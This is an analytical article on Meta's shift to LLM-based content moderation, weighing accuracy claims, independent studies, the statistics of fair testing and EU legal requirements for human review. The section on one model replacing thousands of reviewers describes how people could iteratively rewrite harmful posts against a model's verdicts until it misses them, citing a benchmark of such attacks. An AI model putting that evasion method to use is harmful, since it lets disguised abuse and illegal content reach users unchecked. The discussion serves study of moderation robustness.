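In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations, the same figures Meta reports. But it also removes slightly more harmless posts and catches only a third as many disguised violations. Meta's statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which may mean only the removal of harmless posts. If so, those removals did fall, but Meta's AI could still do as badly on disguised violations as the AI in the table.

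The employees' account is also incomplete, because staff hear from users whose posts have disappeared and seldom learn about misses.

Public incidents don't settle whether AI reviewers would do better either. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of activity, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. On either explanation, the mistake came from automation reacting to behaviour, not from an LLM misreading a post.

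### What a fair test would need

Testing Meta's claim would require human reviewers and the AI to judge the same posts without seeing each other's decisions. People who know the language and the community would then decide which judgments were correct. The results would need to show misses and false alarms for each language and policy, and report disguised posts separately.

Such a test has to be fairly large. If reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts and the AI is wrong about 8.7%, a simple comparison needs roughly 7,900 posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta could easily run one test of that size. Supporting the same claim for Maltese or Estonian, or for coded drug sales, would take thousands more posts of each kind.

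Testing the employees' claims would require comparing wrongful removals, and the time users wait for a correction, in the same languages before and after the change. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and uses the AI only once it consistently performs better than current methods. Experienced reviewers are a sensible standard for plain violations, but if they also supply the correct answers for disguised posts, an AI that recognises a code they don't know will be marked wrong.

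In early results that Meta has also released, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Reviewers may never have been shown those attempts, in which case the result reflects the amount of content the software can check more than its accuracy. In a broader test, a system that detects fake shopping sites reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

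### Independent comparisons

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared several LLMs with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was brand safety, which means identifying material that advertisers don't want beside their ads, such as drugs or military conflict. People were more accurate overall, although Google's Gemini matched or exceeded their recall in two of three categories. The researchers work for a brand-safety company, Zefr, and present the models as a cheaper option.

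The comparison favours people because professional reviewers also supplied the correct answers, and because the models had less to look at. The models received the text, a transcript and still frames taken where the shot changed, while reviewers could watch the first minute in full. An AI reviewer can therefore miss something that happens between two frames, even if it processes everything it is given.

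These videos were probably easier to judge than disguised content. In 89% of the risky ones, signs of risk appeared in more than one of the text, pictures and sound, so a reviewer who missed one sign often had another to catch. But in the Polish post about curtains, a reviewer who missed the flag would also miss the attack. The main commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old by now, and newer ones may well do better.

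A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, did poorly at a different job, identifying hateful tweets. The audit in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, which trained native speakers had labelled. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging many more that weren't hateful. The other systems in the audit had similar trouble. They often mistook ordinary swearing for hate and did particularly badly in non-European languages.

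Part of the problem is that only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Suppose a model catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 tweets, it will flag 261 hateful ones and about 1,990 others, so its precision will be 12%. In a review queue where a tenth of the items are hateful, the same error rates would give a precision of 83%. The audit therefore tests an LLM as a filter for everything people post, and an LLM that reviews only escalated posts could have much better precision. However, escalated posts are harder to judge, so the error rates wouldn't stay the same.

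The audit recommends using AI to rank tweets and people to judge them. The best ranking system for each language placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. People working down such a ranking could prevent 80% of users' exposure to hate in German for about $21 million a year, assuming wages of $20 an hour adjusted for local purchasing power. Doing the same in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's global revenue. Human review therefore looks affordable, but only for tweets near the top of the ranking, and a hateful tweet that looks like a policy opinion would probably be much further down.

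Models can also make very different errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of mostly small models, found that gpt-5.4-mini left nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged, while Llama-3.1-8B tended to flag everything. This matters at Meta because, according to The Decoder, the company had been using Gemini for moderation and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It isn't clear which model produced the 13% and 10% figures.

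None of these studies compared a current leading model with professional reviewers on disguised content.

### What an AI reviewer might notice

An LLM doesn't get tired, so it can read the last caption of the day as carefully as the first. It also judges each post separately, so a run of harmless posts shouldn't make it reluctant to flag the next one, though training could if nearly every example it learned from was harmless. Moderators also don't have to watch any graphic video that software can judge.

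An AI reviewer can also read far more of the surrounding material. Meta describes a case in which someone accessed an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A person reviewing each change separately would see nothing wrong, but the AI recognised the combination as a takeover. A person who saw all three changes together might have noticed too. But a platform can show an AI the whole history for every doubtful post, while a human reviewer with 30 seconds can't read 200 old comments.

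At $20 an hour, a 30-second human verdict costs about 17 cents. If an LLM verdict costs one cent, the platform could spend the other 16 cents on having the model read the profile, the replies and the linked page, or it could keep the money. The Financial Times reported that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its reason is quality.

AI may help most with languages. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and errors can be serious. The campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". An AI reviewer that relied on that translation would have mistaken an insult for support. But even a mediocre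 AI may be an improvement in a language for which a platform has no human reviewers.

An LLM may also recognise a code that the reviewer doesn't. Its training data probably covers the war in Croatia, eating disorder forums and teenage slang, and no single reviewer is likely to know all three equally well. Meta says its systems can adapt to changing code words, emoji meanings and niche subcultures. But the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

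CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, reports that some users write the juice box emoji to mean Jews because "juice" sounds similar. In one post, the emoji appeared over an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz, next to the number six million. A model that considered the emoji and the video together would have plenty of evidence that the post was antisemitic. In a short comment under someone's holiday photograph, the same emoji might be abuse or an ordinary reference to juice, and neither a person nor an AI could tell which without knowing more about the people involved.

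It is hard to test whether a model understands codes, because a good test needs disguises that insiders understand and nobody has yet explained in public. The Knin cartoon, for example, would be a poor test because the Oversight Board published its decision on it in 2022, and a model may have seen the answer in its training data.

Understanding the references would not be enough in the Knin case, because the reviewers seem to have gone wrong mainly in how they read the rule. An LLM that follows the same guidance, or was trained on those reviewers' verdicts, might recognise every reference and still find no violation.

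### One model instead of thousands of people

Human reviewers differ, which makes their verdicts inconsistent but also harder to predict. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of missing a certain disguise. If 100 copies of a post go to 100 reviewers, they will remove about 70. An LLM that always gives the same verdict will remove either all of them or none. Someone who sees one copy stay up therefore knows that the LLM will miss the others too, but would learn much less from seeing one copy get past a human reviewer.

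AI review may also give someone who disguises harmful posts better feedback. At present, a post that stays up was often never reviewed. If an LLM quickly judges every doubtful post, staying up is stronger evidence that the disguise worked. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that leading LLMs missed most harmful texts after the texts were repeatedly rewritten in response to the models' verdicts. Some of the weaknesses carried over to models not used in the rewriting.

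Platforms can limit this by closing accounts that keep submitting variations of a post. In the EU, they can't stop explaining their decisions, because Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires them to tell users why they removed something. Honest users need that explanation to correct a mistake, but it also helps people who disguise their posts work out what to change.

A single model also makes it easier to respond once a disguise is discovered. The platform would have to teach a new code to thousands of human reviewers, and some would forget it. With an LLM, the platform can update the model once, check that the update hasn't caused new false alarms, and have it judge old posts again. But the platform can learn only from misses that somebody finds, and it loses the advantage if the people disguising posts learn faster.

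Those misses become harder to find when several layers of moderation use similar models. In the tests on scientific papers described earlier, different AI systems tended to overlook the same planted errors, and a filter and a reviewer built on the same model would presumably overlook even more of the same things. Meta also uses AI to help measure prevalence. If one family of models filters posts, reviews them and labels the sample used to measure prevalence, a disguised post that those models miss could stay up without affecting any published figure.

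The models may also make some of the same errors as people. The Decoder reports that Meta trained them on reviewers' past decisions, and heise says these included decisions on appeals. Appeals correct many wrongful removals but few failures to catch disguised posts, so a model trained on them could learn to remove fewer jokes and reclaimed slurs without getting any better at recognising coded advertisements.

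A platform can reduce the overlap by using a model from another developer as a second check and sending disagreements to people. It could also have people with relevant knowledge judge a random sample without seeing the AI's decision. Both cost money, and the second requires the kind of staff platforms are now letting go.

### Where the law keeps people involved

EU law doesn't require a person to look at a post before a platform removes it or leaves it up. Software can make the first decision, even on a user's report, but Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to tell that user it used automation.

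Article 20 covers complaints about moderation decisions. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a removed post or a suspended account, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform left it up. The platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Small companies are mostly exempt.

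The word "supervise" is open to interpretation. Having a reviewer read every complaint would clearly count as supervision. It is less clear whether having an employee approve hundreds of an LLM's proposed answers an hour would count. People tend to move towards an AI's suggestions, so the employee might add very little.

Reading the complaints properly would not be especially expensive in at least one category. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million EU complaints about reported posts it had left up. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 16,000 hours, or 17 full-time reviewers for six months. At five minutes each, which might be enough to work out an unfamiliar caption, it would take about 170 reviewers.

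Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people a more general right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing an account that provides someone's income is more likely to count as a significant effect than losing a single post.

Courts can also push a platform into more specific commitments. During Brazil's presidential election in October, the electoral court told Meta to give the two candidates the same treatment or pay about $98,000 a day. Wallace reports that Meta's response listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts. Prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied with its rulings.

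Nearly all of these protections begin when somebody objects, so they guard against an AI reviewer's false alarms much better than against its misses.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board is studying how companies should use LLMs for moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) asks for public comments on how LLMs compare with older filters and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could test and audit them. It also asks about languages with little training data and posts that combine text, images and sound.

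The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, which could let it examine cases that outside researchers never see. But the access is confidential, so readers of the Board's report may have to trust its conclusions without seeing the underlying data. In March, the co-chairs urged Meta to publish the results of its tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They wanted to know how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

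The Board has not yet published its findings. Judging by its past cases, it would be useful to ask Meta how often the new system recognises coded posts that several reviewers had cleared.
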